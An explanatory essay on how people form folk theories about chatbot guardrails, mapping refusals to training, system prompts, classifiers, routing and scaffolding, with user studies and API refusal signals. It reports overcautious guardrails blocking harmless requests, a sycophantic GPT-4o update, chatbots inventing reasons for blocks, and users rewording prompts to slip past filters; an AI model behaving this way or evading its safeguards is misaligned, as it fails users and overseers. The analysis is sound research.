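# How people work out where an AI system's guardrails are

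## What guardrails are and what a folk theory is

A guardrail is any mechanism that stops or alters an AI system's output for reasons of safety, law or policy. Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use several at once. When a guardrail is triggered, the user may get a refusal, an error message, a more formal tone or a less detailed answer, often with no indication of which mechanism caused it. Social scientists call the informal explanations that people then form and share folk theories.

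Engineers have two broad ways of making a model's output safe. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as internal fine-tuning, which changes the model, and external guardrails, which monitor its inputs and outputs. That division is too coarse for a product with hidden instructions, a choice of several models and much ordinary software around them. A finer division has five layers, or parts of the system where a guardrail operates: training, system prompt, classifier, routing and scaffolding.

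### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot what dose of paracetamol damages the liver. The answer is in any pharmacology textbook, but a person planning self-harm could type the same words, so every layer might act on the question. The process usually starts with the scaffolding and ends with a last check on the answer, though products differ and some leave out a step.

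The scaffolding is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and handles its output. Before the model receives the student's sentence, the scaffolding joins it to the earlier conversation and, depending on the settings, to notes from past chats and instructions for tools such as web search. A guardrail in the scaffolding can be as simple as a line of code that withholds a tool or adds a warning to the input. The company's engineers can change it with any software update, and the user sees either a missing feature or no change.

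Outsiders know little about this layer. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its ability to end abusive conversations, which Anthropic's published instructions for that model did not mention. The model replied that the software adds extra blocks of text depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but the company's documentation supports the general point. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core instructions, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on versions it does not publish, according to the same page.

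Those core instructions are the system prompt, which is text that the company or developer places before the conversation, usually unseen by the user. An earlier version of the same documentation, Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), contains the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. Its rules forbid work on malicious code even where the user seems to have a good reason, and they favour shorter replies if a conversation "feels risky or off". If a person mentions emotional distress and then asks for information that could be used for self-harm, such as information about medications, the model should withhold it and address the distress. A student who first complains about a dreadful week on the ward may therefore get sympathy instead of the number they asked for.

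A system prompt is text, so a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Willison's archive of the published prompts shows that Anthropic revised the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 after three months and the one for Claude Opus 4 twice, without changing either model's version number. The user sees a refusal in the chatbot's ordinary voice. Developers who use Claude through its API (application programming interface) do not get Anthropic's consumer prompt, so the same model can decline a request in the app and answer it in a developer's product.

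The next guardrail is the input classifier, a separate model or filter that checks the request and can block it or trigger another step. Some classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by type of harm. Others, as Gao and colleagues note, are themselves language models that use a written list of hazards. In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic calls its classifiers "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding, and concedes that benign requests sometimes set them off. A false positive is a harmless request that a guardrail treats as harmful, and the student's question may well be one.

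A company can tighten or loosen a classifier without changing the main model. It can also release one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026), a report on their testing, describes as configurations of a single model "with different levels of safeguards". Some companies give developers some control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini data from the API with every safety filter off except one for core harms, which nobody outside Google can disable. People using the Gemini app had no control over the filters. When a classifier blocks a request, the user typically sees an error or a stock message.

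Routing sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. When a safeguard triggers the switch, engineers call it a fallback. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI announced in September 2025 that a "real-time router" could move some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A question about overdoses might well be rerouted. The company sets the routing rules on its servers and can change them. The user may get a notice of the switch, as with Claude Fable 5's fallbacks, or may notice only that the replies sound different.

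Then the trained model produces an answer. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model itself declines certain requests. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of helpful and harmful answers steer the training. This layer is the slowest to change, because only someone who holds the weights can alter it and a new behaviour takes a new round of training and testing. Restoring an earlier version is quicker. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the update produced overly flattering answers. The student sees a refusal in fluent prose, fitted to the question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may bring a full answer.

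An output classifier checks that answer and can replace it with a preset message. The company can adjust it as easily as the input classifier. Noels and colleagues studied the replies of 14 models to questions about political figures. They counted identical refusals and took their recurrence across clearly different questions as a sign of a preset message. They assumed that error messages and preset messages come from moderation rules outside the model, and that refusals with varied wording come from its training. This is a reasonable working assumption, but a rule in the system prompt also produces refusals with varied wording, so such a refusal could come from at least two layers.

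A company can also insert text in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 lists six "reminders" that the model may receive after a classifier fires or some other condition is met, and Anthropic adds one of them to the end of the user's own message. Companies can also use a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that changes the model's internal activity as it runs and pushes the output in a chosen direction. Anthropic's first system card for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed this technique for a safeguard that users would not see. Anthropic has since replaced that safeguard with a fallback to another model.

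### Thermostats and news feeds

The student who reads "I can't help with that" cannot see this machinery and will come up with an explanation anyway. Anthropologists studied this habit long before chatbots existed. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) defines both parts of the term "folk theory". "Folk" means that a social group shares the explanation and that its members acquired it from everyday experience or from one another, rather than from the scientific literature or controlled experiments that specialists use. "Theory" means that the explanation uses abstractions, which apply to many similar situations, enable predictions and guide behaviour.

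Kempton studied how Michigan residents understood their home thermostats. Some held what Kempton called the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the temperature and keeps it steady by switching the furnace on and off. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially correct. Others held the valve theory, that the dial works like a gas pedal and a higher setting makes the heat come faster. In fact, the furnace runs at one constant rate. Of 12 people Kempton interviewed closely, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. From these interviews, a survey of 38 houses in Wales and a questionnaire for 43 students in Massachusetts, Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least some of the valve theory. Kempton acknowledged that this was limited evidence for a national estimate.

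The valve theory is wrong, but it works rather well. Valve theorists turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. A self-regulating thermostat shouldn't need this, but in many houses the outlying rooms do cool down in cold weather, and the extra heat helps. When they come home to a cold house, they turn the dial well past the temperature they want. This doesn't make the furnace work faster, but cold walls and furniture make a person feel colder than the air is, so overshooting for a while does bring comfort sooner. The valve theory also correctly predicts that lower settings burn less fuel, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its shell. One woman reported that her husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heat down saved nothing because the furnace would have to make up the difference afterwards. His theory of the device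 was more accurate, but following his advice would use more fuel. The valve theory also has drawbacks, because it encourages people to keep adjusting the dial and wastes energy when they forget to turn the heat back down.

Such theories are also hard to change. An informant called Bill, who firmly believed the valve theory, worked out a partial feedback theory during the interview to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten the feedback theory. A large gap in the study is that Kempton had thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey but did not interview the people who lived in them, so the evidence that theory affects behaviour is mainly what the Michigan informants said they did.

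People can turn a thermostat's dial and feel what happens, but Facebook's news feed, where software selects which friends' posts people see, gave its users much less evidence of how it worked. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 62.5% did not know the posts were selected. These participants thought they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. The researchers then used their own program, FeedVis, to show each person all their friends' posts beside the ones Facebook had displayed. Several participants discovered that they had misjudged people, having assumed that a silent friend never posted, had left Facebook, or did not consider them close enough to share things with.

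The 15 participants who knew about the selection had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that with so much material there must be a filter. All 15 had used at least one of Facebook's settings to adjust their feed, whereas years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn about an algorithm by actively engaging with it, and that exposure alone is not enough. They may be right, but the cause could also run the other way, since somebody who already suspects a filter has more reason to look for its settings.

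Either way, the theories affected how people used the feed. Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up, and 21 of them said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for instance by rationing their "likes" or liking more posts from friends they wanted to keep in view. A further paper from the group, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, reports ten folk theories of how the feed chose its posts, some of which surprised the researchers.

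### How much mechanism a theory contains

Folk theories range from a vague sense that a computer is involved to an account detailed enough to draw as a flow chart. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ users of social platforms, who had strong reasons to care who would see their posts, through seven weeks of written and visual exercises and then interviewed them. DeVito sorted their theorising into four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. The nursing student's refusal could prompt a theory at any of these levels.

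| Level | What the person believes about a system | The refused question about paracetamol |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Something automatic is at work, with no particular effect in mind | "Some kind of computer thing is going on here." |
| Causal powers | The system causes a specific outcome | "There's a safety system that blocks questions about overdoses." |
| Mechanistic fragments | The system weighs several identifiable factors | "It looks at the drug, the word 'dose' and how upset I sounded earlier." |
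| Mechanistic ordering | The factors operate along definite paths, often as if-then rules | "A filter reads the message first. If it finds a drug and a harmful amount, a stricter model takes over; if not, the normal one answers." |

The levels measure how complex a theory is, not how accurate it is, and DeVito deliberately did not distinguish changes that had really happened on a platform from changes that a user only perceived. The student with the if-then account could be wrong at every step, and has more chances to be wrong than the student with bare awareness, who claims very little.

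DeVito's participants were good at noticing that something had changed but much worse at identifying what. All but three noticed some change in how a platform's algorithms behaved. But when DeVito asked them to list algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the changes they listed were to visible features such as menus and buttons. One participant, whose posts were getting fewer reactions than before, wrote: "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Either a change in Facebook's software or a change in the friends' habits could explain the drop in reactions.

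### Detection, location and motive

Suppose the student concludes that the company added a new filter because it fears lawsuits. This conclusion combines three claims: that something intervened or changed (detection); that it happened in a particular layer, here a classifier (location); and that the company did it for a particular reason (motive). Evidence that settles one claim may not settle the others.

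People can overlook a real mechanism or infer one that isn't there. Most of the Facebook users in Illinois didn't notice a filter that operated on their feed every day. A chatbot user who gets two different answers to the same question can conclude that the policy has changed, when the model's random choice of words could explain the difference.

People who misplace the cause of something tend to get the motive wrong too, because they are trying to explain the wrong agent's behavior. One participant, whose remark gave Eslami and colleagues the title of their paper, had correctly noticed that she never saw a certain friend post anything. She attributed this to the friend and concluded that the two of them were not close, but the cause was most likely Facebook's software.

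A guardrail's location also affects what a person can usefully do next. Switching from a consumer app to the API removes a rule in the app's system prompt but not the model's refusal training. If a router is overriding the user's choice of model, choosing the same model again will not help. As with the thermostat, though, a mistaken theory can be good enough to act on. A student who blames a keyword filter may rewrite the question in clinical language and get an answer. If the refusal came from the model's training, the rewrite worked because it supplied a more innocent context, but the student becomes more confident that a filter was responsible.

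Motive is the hardest of the three to check, even for a careful observer. Willison compared the published system prompts of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section against reproducing song lyrics and drawing known characters. In one of its examples, the model declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. This is about as strong as evidence of a guardrail's location gets from outside a company. Willison also doubted it was a coincidence that the section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics. That guess about motive is plausible, but it rests on timing alone. Noels and colleagues had the same problem with 156,486 responses. They found that 3.3% were refusals, but they caution that intent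 is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" whether or not anyone intended it.

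## What people believe about chatbots and their refusals

How people explain a chatbot's refusal depends on how they think it produces answers. Someone who believes it copies answers from a database will suspect a different obstacle from someone who believes it composes each sentence afresh. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults about how chatbots work. They weighted the sample to represent the country and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never tried one. Searchlight's analysis was mostly about attitudes to AI, but the full data set is public, and a blog post, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), breaks down the answers about how chatbots work.

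### Databases, scripts and guesses

When asked what a chatbot is for, 86% of people correctly chose writing and answering questions with text over options such as playing video games and controlling robots. Far fewer knew how it produces an answer. Only 28% chose the correct description, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", while 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought the chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. On how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

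Regular users were no better than anyone else at describing how a chatbot answers. Of these users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database. But frequent users and college graduates did better on how AI learns. One possible reason is that the news often mentions the books and websites that companies train on, while nothing on the screen shows whether a sentence was generated or retrieved. The first result also fits what Eslami and colleagues found on Facebook, where people could be members for years without learning that software selected which of their friends' posts they saw.

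Chatbot use has grown since Searchlight's poll. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding from June 2026 that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Searchlight's poll implies a higher figure, 58%, for August 2025, so the two pollsters probably worded the question differently or reached different people. Regular users did no better in 2025, so wider use alone is little reason to expect that fewer people now hold the database belief.

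The 45% needs some care, though, because respondents chose from a short list, and even a person who had never thought about the matter had to pick something. The database answer is also partly right for chatbots that search the web before replying. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) reports that some participants pictured a chatbot's sources as both a mass of unstructured text and a structured database. A single-choice question would have recorded only one of those views.

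None of these questions was about refusals, but we can still infer which guardrails each belief makes easy or hard to imagine.

| Belief about how a chatbot answers | Share | What a refusal would be | Real guardrail that comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks the answer up in a database | 45% | The entry is missing, or somebody has locked it | Scaffolding that withholds a search tool or a source |
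| It guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Declining is one more learned pattern | Refusal training |
| It follows a script | 21% | Somebody wrote this reply for this kind of question | A classifier that triggers a preset message |
| A human writes each answer | 6% | A person decided not to help | None, though some companies have staff review flagged content |

Someone who believes in the database should expect the same question to get the same result every time. If the chatbot refuses the nursing student's question about paracetamol on Monday and answers it on Tuesday, this person has more reason to think that the company unlocked something overnight than to suspect chance. The script theory is correct for preset refusal messages but wrong for the fluent refusals that a model composes itself. It also implies that someone wrote every refusal, which invites speculation about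 the writer's motive. The third of respondents who thought that programmers write rules for the chatbot would probably look for a rule that somebody could read out and correct. A system prompt does contain such rules, but refusal training does not leave a list of them in the model's weights.

Next-word prediction is the correct answer, but it describes only the model. A person could know it and never suspect that a separate classifier had screened the question first, or that a router had sent it to another model. The share of people who could locate a guardrail is therefore probably lower than 28%.

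There is less evidence about the individual layers, but some exists on system prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people and found that 43.1% knew that such instructions exist, 45% suspected it and 11.9% had no idea. The respondents were keen users. About 44% used AI at least daily, and on average they rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100. It is also easy to say you suspected something once somebody has explained it. The figures therefore can't represent the general public, and they are hard to compare with Searchlight's.

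One participant in the study by Neumann and colleagues connected refusals to the system prompt on their own, writing that when the AI turned down an innocent request, "I get curious about the system prompt limiting the AI". Another feared that the instructions "could reflect the company's agenda", and a third that companies would steer the AI towards answers that benefited them. When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, biased worldviews received the most, with an average of 16.4. Participants also saw real instructions on seven topics, and were most comfortable with those on safety and legal compliance. Safety was also at the top of their list of benefits. They seem to have accepted that a company would restrict its chatbot for safety, but to have doubted that safety was its only reason.

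### Where the theories come from

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, held focus groups with laypeople and sorted their folk theories into three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what a user can expect of it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used the chatbot.

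People could form theories about refusals from the same materials. Somebody who takes "machine learning" to mean that the chatbot learns from every conversation may conclude that it has learned to distrust them. "Filter", the usual word for a classifier, suggests a sieve that catches particular words. People who have used a school computer with blocked websites may think of a refused question as another blocked site. These ideas are understandable, but each could be wrong in a particular case.

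Ordinary language pushes people towards another explanation, that the chatbot itself decided to refuse. In interviews in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), people lacked words for how chatbots process information and fell back on human ones such as "thinking" and "reading". Conversation itself may encourage this. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an overview by researchers, points out that people normally work out what others think and intend by talking to them. They can do the same with a chatbot, and can form beliefs about how it works after a few natural-sounding replies.

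Image generators prompt similar explanations. For *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico (2025) interviewed 20 people and observed how they explained the output of Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images. Their theories varied widely, and they attributed a variety of "mental states" to the model. Some of their reasoning was inductive, going from particular results to a general rule, and some was deductive, going from a general idea to what it implies for a particular result. A user who reasons inductively about refusals might notice that five blocked requests all contained the word "blood" and infer that the word is banned. A user who reasons deductively might start from the belief that the company fears bad publicity and count each new refusal as another example. Seeing "blood" get through once can correct the first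 user, but the second user's theory is harder to disprove because it fits almost any refusal.

Expertise also affects how people interpret a chatbot's behaviour. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer-science background or long experience of chatbots treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices took it for an autonomous act by the model and found it uncanny. Both groups could misread a refusal, which may be a company's filter working as intended rather than a malfunction or the model's own decision.

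*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people read clues. The study was about privacy, but its method would work equally well for guardrails. The researchers asked 21 American adults who had used chatbots to start booking a New York hotel with both Gemini and ChatGPT, using prepared prompts and a false identity. Each participant then drew the path they thought the information took and explained the drawing aloud.

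The drawings for Gemini fell into four types. Nine people thought the chatbot passed their details straight to a hotel service. Four saw it as an interface to Google, which did the actual work. Four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing, and the remaining four gave Gemini the main role, with Google as a source of data. For ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia, all 21 drew the chatbot handing the request to Expedia and left OpenAI out.

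Wang and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to the Expedia logo on ChatGPT's screen, which led people to conclude that Expedia was handling the search. Gemini displayed a Google Hotels icon, but most participants did not notice it, since many considered the service part of Google. Privacy concerns also varied with people's theories. Twenty of the 21 participants had concerns about Gemini, and only five had any about ChatGPT.

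People may have worried more about Gemini partly because it seemed to do more with their details, not only because of the icon. ChatGPT gave people a link and left them to finish the booking on Expedia's own site, while Gemini appeared to complete it. When the live booking failed, the researchers showed a screenshot of a successful one. The general point that people build their theories from whatever is named on the screen is still persuasive. Agreement among users doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since Wang and colleagues judge all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate, including the one that all 21 people shared.

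Users can rarely see who made a guardrail. If a classifier blocks a question and the screen shows only the chatbot's name, the obvious candidates to blame are the chatbot and the company. Someone who thinks of Gemini and Google as one entity will probably see a refusal as Google's decision, while someone who doesn't think about OpenAI may attribute a refusal to ChatGPT itself.

### What Reddit users blamed

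Forums offer evidence about refusals in particular, because people go there to complain about them. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums for 16 terms, such as "censor", "filter" and "guardrail". The forums covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity AI, the image generator Midjourney, and the version of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E in Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers read all 5,185 posts they found and kept 1,123, with 33,465 comments, in which people discussed moderation in general or described what had happened to them during creative work, such as writing a story or making a picture. They then drew 130 of these posts at random, with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each post and comment by theme. No new themes appeared after about the halfway point.

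Users of three of the six tools praised the guardrails. One was glad that OpenAI prevented people from faking pictures as evidence of adultery. But users of five of the tools complained that harmless requests set off the guardrails and that the guardrails were inconsistent. Users of all six objected that the guardrails ignored context and treated horror, fantasy or romance as if the writer meant harm. Sometimes users got only a generic notice or "I can't assist with that request", and had to come up with their own explanation.

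The most concrete theory was that the company keeps a list of banned words. A DALL-E user who wanted a portrait decided that "headshot" was on it because the word can also mean a shooting. Users widely believed that Midjourney and DALL-E worked this way, although the companies did not describe the method in their policies or publish a list. People tested the theory by rewording their prompts, and one complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words responsible. A successful rewrite doesn't show that the filter uses a word list, however, because a more sophisticated classifier that judges the whole sentence might also block a prompt containing "headshot" and allow it once the word is removed.

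Other users blamed chance. One explained that even harmless words leave room for imagery the user does not control, which might then set off the filters: "It's just an RNG [random number generator] game with loosely curated results." This sophisticated theory places the guardrail after the model, where output classifiers do operate, and explains why a prompt can fail once and then succeed. Gao and colleagues think most of the inconsistencies could come from randomness and biases in the moderation algorithms. That is a sensible default explanation, but they had no access to the companies' systems and could not check any particular case.

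A third group suspected that the system treats people differently according to their history. A ChatGPT user wrote that it "always quit with my friends who constantly try to break it", but let through 95% of the user's own attempts. The comparison is weak because the friends were sending different requests. Still, the suspicion is not far-fetched, since companies do warn and suspend accounts for repeated violations, and it is easy to suppose that they also adjust the filter. One DALL-E user wrote that a hidden "ban" counter added a strike for every rejected prompt.

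The last of these theories concerned the developers' motives. A user found that DALL-E rejected prompts naming Elon Musk and the podcaster Joe Rogan but accepted other famous people, and concluded, "Seems like the Developers are letting their personal bias get in the way." An incomplete list of names or a classifier with uneven training data would produce the same pattern. Either could also explain why a Copilot user couldn't get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but had no trouble with Nightwing and Starfire, who are also comic-book heroes. That user only reported the discrepancy. Users seem to look for favouritism when the names belong to real people, even though the evidence is of the same kind.

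### Bland writing

Some users complained that when they asked for a story or an argument, they got something plain and relentlessly positive, or a piece that avoided any debatable position. They took this for moderation, but Gao and colleagues attribute the blandness mainly to value alignment, the fine-tuning of a model to give responses that fit widely accepted opinions, rather than to a content filter.

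This is one of the few cases where researchers say that a popular theory about refusals and censorship puts the cause in the wrong place. The users were right that something had changed the writing. If the company trained the model to avoid contentious material for safety or policy reasons, the cause was a guardrail. But the users thought a moderator was withholding a bolder draft, and according to the researchers, the model wrote only the bland one.

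The correction is plausible but not proven. Gao and colleagues support it with earlier research on alignment, not an experiment on the tools themselves. An instruction in the system prompt to be balanced on controversial subjects could also make an essay timid. Not all bland prose comes from safety guardrails. A model may write dull fiction because the people who rated its answers during training liked cheerful endings.

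### How forums spread and correct theories

On a forum, people quickly build on one person's guess about why a chatbot refused a request. The 130 posts in the sample drew about 30 comments each, so a user who described a refusal and named a cause could expect many replies. Others describe refusals they have received, and a reader may accept the theory before ever having a request blocked. People also use forums to check whether a change is real. In *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts on romance with AI, one poster asks, "Was the filter reinforced this month?"

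If 30 strangers report on the same day that a familiar request has stopped working, that is much better evidence of a change than one person's report. Pooled reports are less useful for working out where the guardrail is, because people's explanations are no longer independent once they have read one another's. All 30 may blame a keyword filter because the first person to post did.

Researchers can pick up a theory this way too. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), which examines comments by users of OpenAI's video generator Sora, states that many users "learn that moderation operates through keyword filtering". The evidence is that rewording a request can get it through, but, as with "headshot", a filter that responds to meaning would also let some reworded requests through. Sora users also complained that the rules kept changing.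 One wrote that the AI had allowed something yesterday but not today, which could also have happened by chance.

Forum users also correct each other's errors. Several users in Gao and colleagues' sample had asked a chatbot why it blocked something and received nonsense. When DALL-E's filter blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes, ChatGPT told one of these users that it didn't know the reason. Another user, rather than the company, correctly explained that "ChatGPT doesn't actually know why the content policy kicked in" and that, if asked, it invents something based on the prompt.

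Forum members are well placed to correct a general misconception like this one, because any of them may know how language models work, but they can't easily settle whether Midjourney banned a certain word on a particular day, since only the company has the records. Official channels gave little help. Users of three of the tools complained about appeals, and one user waited five months to recover an account. Gao and colleagues coded themes and did not follow individual threads over time, so their study can't show whether good corrections usually persuade other members or get lost among later complaints.

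### What forum samples cannot show

Nobody can calculate from these posts how often guardrails block harmless requests. The researchers searched for words like "ban" and "censor" and then kept only posts about moderation, so the sample excludes users whose requests all went smoothly. Most people with a grievance presumably never post about it. Those who do give their own side and may leave out the part of the prompt that caused the trouble.

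For similar reasons, the study can't show how popular each theory is. A finding for "five of the six tools" means that the researchers saw the complaint in discussions of five tools, whether 50 people made it or two. They found extensive discussions of ChatGPT but only seven relevant posts about Perplexity. The sample is also about stories and pictures, and a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who asks about malicious code may have quite different theories.

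The age of the posts is another limitation. The search had no starting date, so the sample mixes complaints about several generations of models and filters, and two users who seem to contradict each other may have been describing different systems. The search ended in October 2024, almost a year before OpenAI announced that a router could move sensitive conversations to another model. Users who noticed a sudden change of tone before then had no such announcement to explain it, while words like "filter" and "censorship" were already in use.

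## What outward behaviour can reveal about a guardrail's location

The Reddit users who blamed a word list, bad luck or a biased developer had little evidence beyond the refusal itself. A chatbot's behaviour gives clues about which layer intervened, but most are consistent with more than one. Developers can see the most informative clues, but people using an app cannot.

### What app users can see

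App users have the wording of a reply, its timing, whether it stays on the screen, and any notice that comes with it.

Varied wording suggests that a model wrote the refusal, and a recurring sentence suggests a preset message, as Noels and colleagues assumed. But the AI company may not have written that message. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, advises them to write their own friendly messages for when a classifier blocks a request. The apologetic sentence in a homework app may therefore come from the app's developer.

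Delays are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra automated check can delay a ChatGPT response, which then either continues or never appears. OpenAI may do this to individual users whose requests look suspicious, according to its developer guide to safety checks, so two people can send the same words and wait different lengths of time. A long pause followed by no response is fairly good evidence of a check outside the model, but a long pause before a normal answer is very weak evidence, because reasoning models and busy servers also cause delays.

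Sometimes an answer appears and then vanishes. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains how this can happen in apps built on its Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models. By default, the service holds back the model's text, filters it one chunk at a time and releases each chunk that passes. The reader sees the text arrive in bursts, which shows only that a filter is running. Developers can choose a faster mode that releases the text immediately, while the filters are still checking it. A filter may then flag a problem up to about 1,000 characters late, and the app has to remove text the reader has already seen. Only approved customers could use this mode when Microsoft announced it in November 2023, but all customers now can.

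When an app shows no notice, a deleted answer is probably the best clue a user gets about a guardrail's location. The model wrote the text, so neither its training nor its instructions prevented it from answering, and something must have removed the answer afterwards. An output classifier is the obvious candidate, though a bug in the app could also delete it.

Some notices nearly reveal where a guardrail is. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that when a classifier triggers a fallback, the app displays a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that answered. The user learns that a guardrail was triggered and where it is, but not which words triggered it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of past chats, connected apps, search results and files. Someone who gets the notice after a harmless message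 may search that message for a forbidden word when the cause was a document they attached earlier.

The app then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, unless the user changes it back. A disappointing answer to a question about gardening could therefore result from an earlier question about computer security. A classifier may also have intervened even if the app didn't switch models. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends flagged security requests to one older model and flagged biology requests to another, but blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.

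OpenAI says that seeing one of its notices about an additional check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

### What developers can see

Developers receive the same text along with data that their software can read. Web services attach a status code to every reply, such as 200 if the request succeeded or 400 if the server rejected it. The AI companies add their own fields, such as a stop reason, which records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's API reference, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Google's *Safety settings* and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describe the following signals.

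| Company | The model itself declines | A safeguard blocks the request | A filter stops the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary text | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" | Stop reason "refusal" after some of the text |
| OpenAI | An output item of the type "refusal" | An error, for example with the code "cyber_policy" | A response marked incomplete, with the reason "content_filter" |
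| Google (Gemini API) | No special mark listed | Status 400, with a code such as "safety", "jailbreak" or "blocklist" | Status 400, with the code "safety" |
| Microsoft (Azure) | No special mark listed | Status 400, with the code "content_filter" | Finish reason "content_filter" |

Signals such as stop reasons are much better evidence of a guardrail's location than the wording of a refusal. A developer who sees Anthropic's stop reason usually doesn't need to speculate about training and system prompts. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories that may accompany it, including "cyber", "bio" and "general_harms". If another model takes over, the response names the model that declined, the model that answered and the category.

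Even so, the signals have gaps. Anthropic sometimes leaves the category empty because the refusal fits none of the available categories. When a developer has set up fallbacks, Anthropic also keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered a conversation, and sends later messages straight to that model. No model declines those messages, so they carry no marker of a switch, and the developer has to find the evidence in the usage record. Software that only counts errors will also miss classifier refusals, because they have the status code for success.

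OpenAI introduced the "refusal" item with Structured Outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format, so that software could tell a refusal from a badly formatted answer. A model can still decline in ordinary prose, so the item's absence doesn't prove that nothing was refused. When the item does appear, it identifies the model as the source of the refusal but doesn't show whether training or an instruction caused it.

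Some codes are nearly useless for finding a layer. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the same family of models on Google's cloud service, lists the codes "OTHER" and "unspecified" alongside more specific codes for personal information or text that repeats a source. Under "OTHER", Google notes that its service does not support every language. A developer who gets that code for a question in an unsupported language could easily mistake a technical limit for a safety rule.

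According to the same documentation, Google does not update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released. If a developer's requests suddenly start failing on the same version with the same settings, those filters are probably not the cause. Google makes no such promise in the documentation about the filters that customers cannot adjust. The adjustable filters are also off by default in the Gemini API for Gemini 2.5 and later, so a refusal under the default settings is more likely to come from the model itself or from a protection that is always on.

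Developers have another advantage because they write their own system prompts. If the prompt limits the model to cooking, the developer can see why it refused a question about tax, while the app's user sees only the refusal.

### Why different layers look the same

Users can't tell from the wording of a refusal alone which layer produced it, because every layer can produce the same text. A company can train a model to use a stock phrase, write that phrase into a system prompt or attach it to a classifier. The chatbot's software can also show it after a timeout.

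A case from Microsoft's support forum shows that even a developer can struggle to locate a guardrail from a model's behaviour. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, had turned off all the content filters for GPT-4.1, but the model still responded to the Japanese word for a red-bean pancake with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The same word in another Japanese script did not trigger the refusal. A moderator for Microsoft replied that the model's own refusal behaviour was the likely cause, but a few paragraphs later blamed its "internal risk classifier", which is a different layer.

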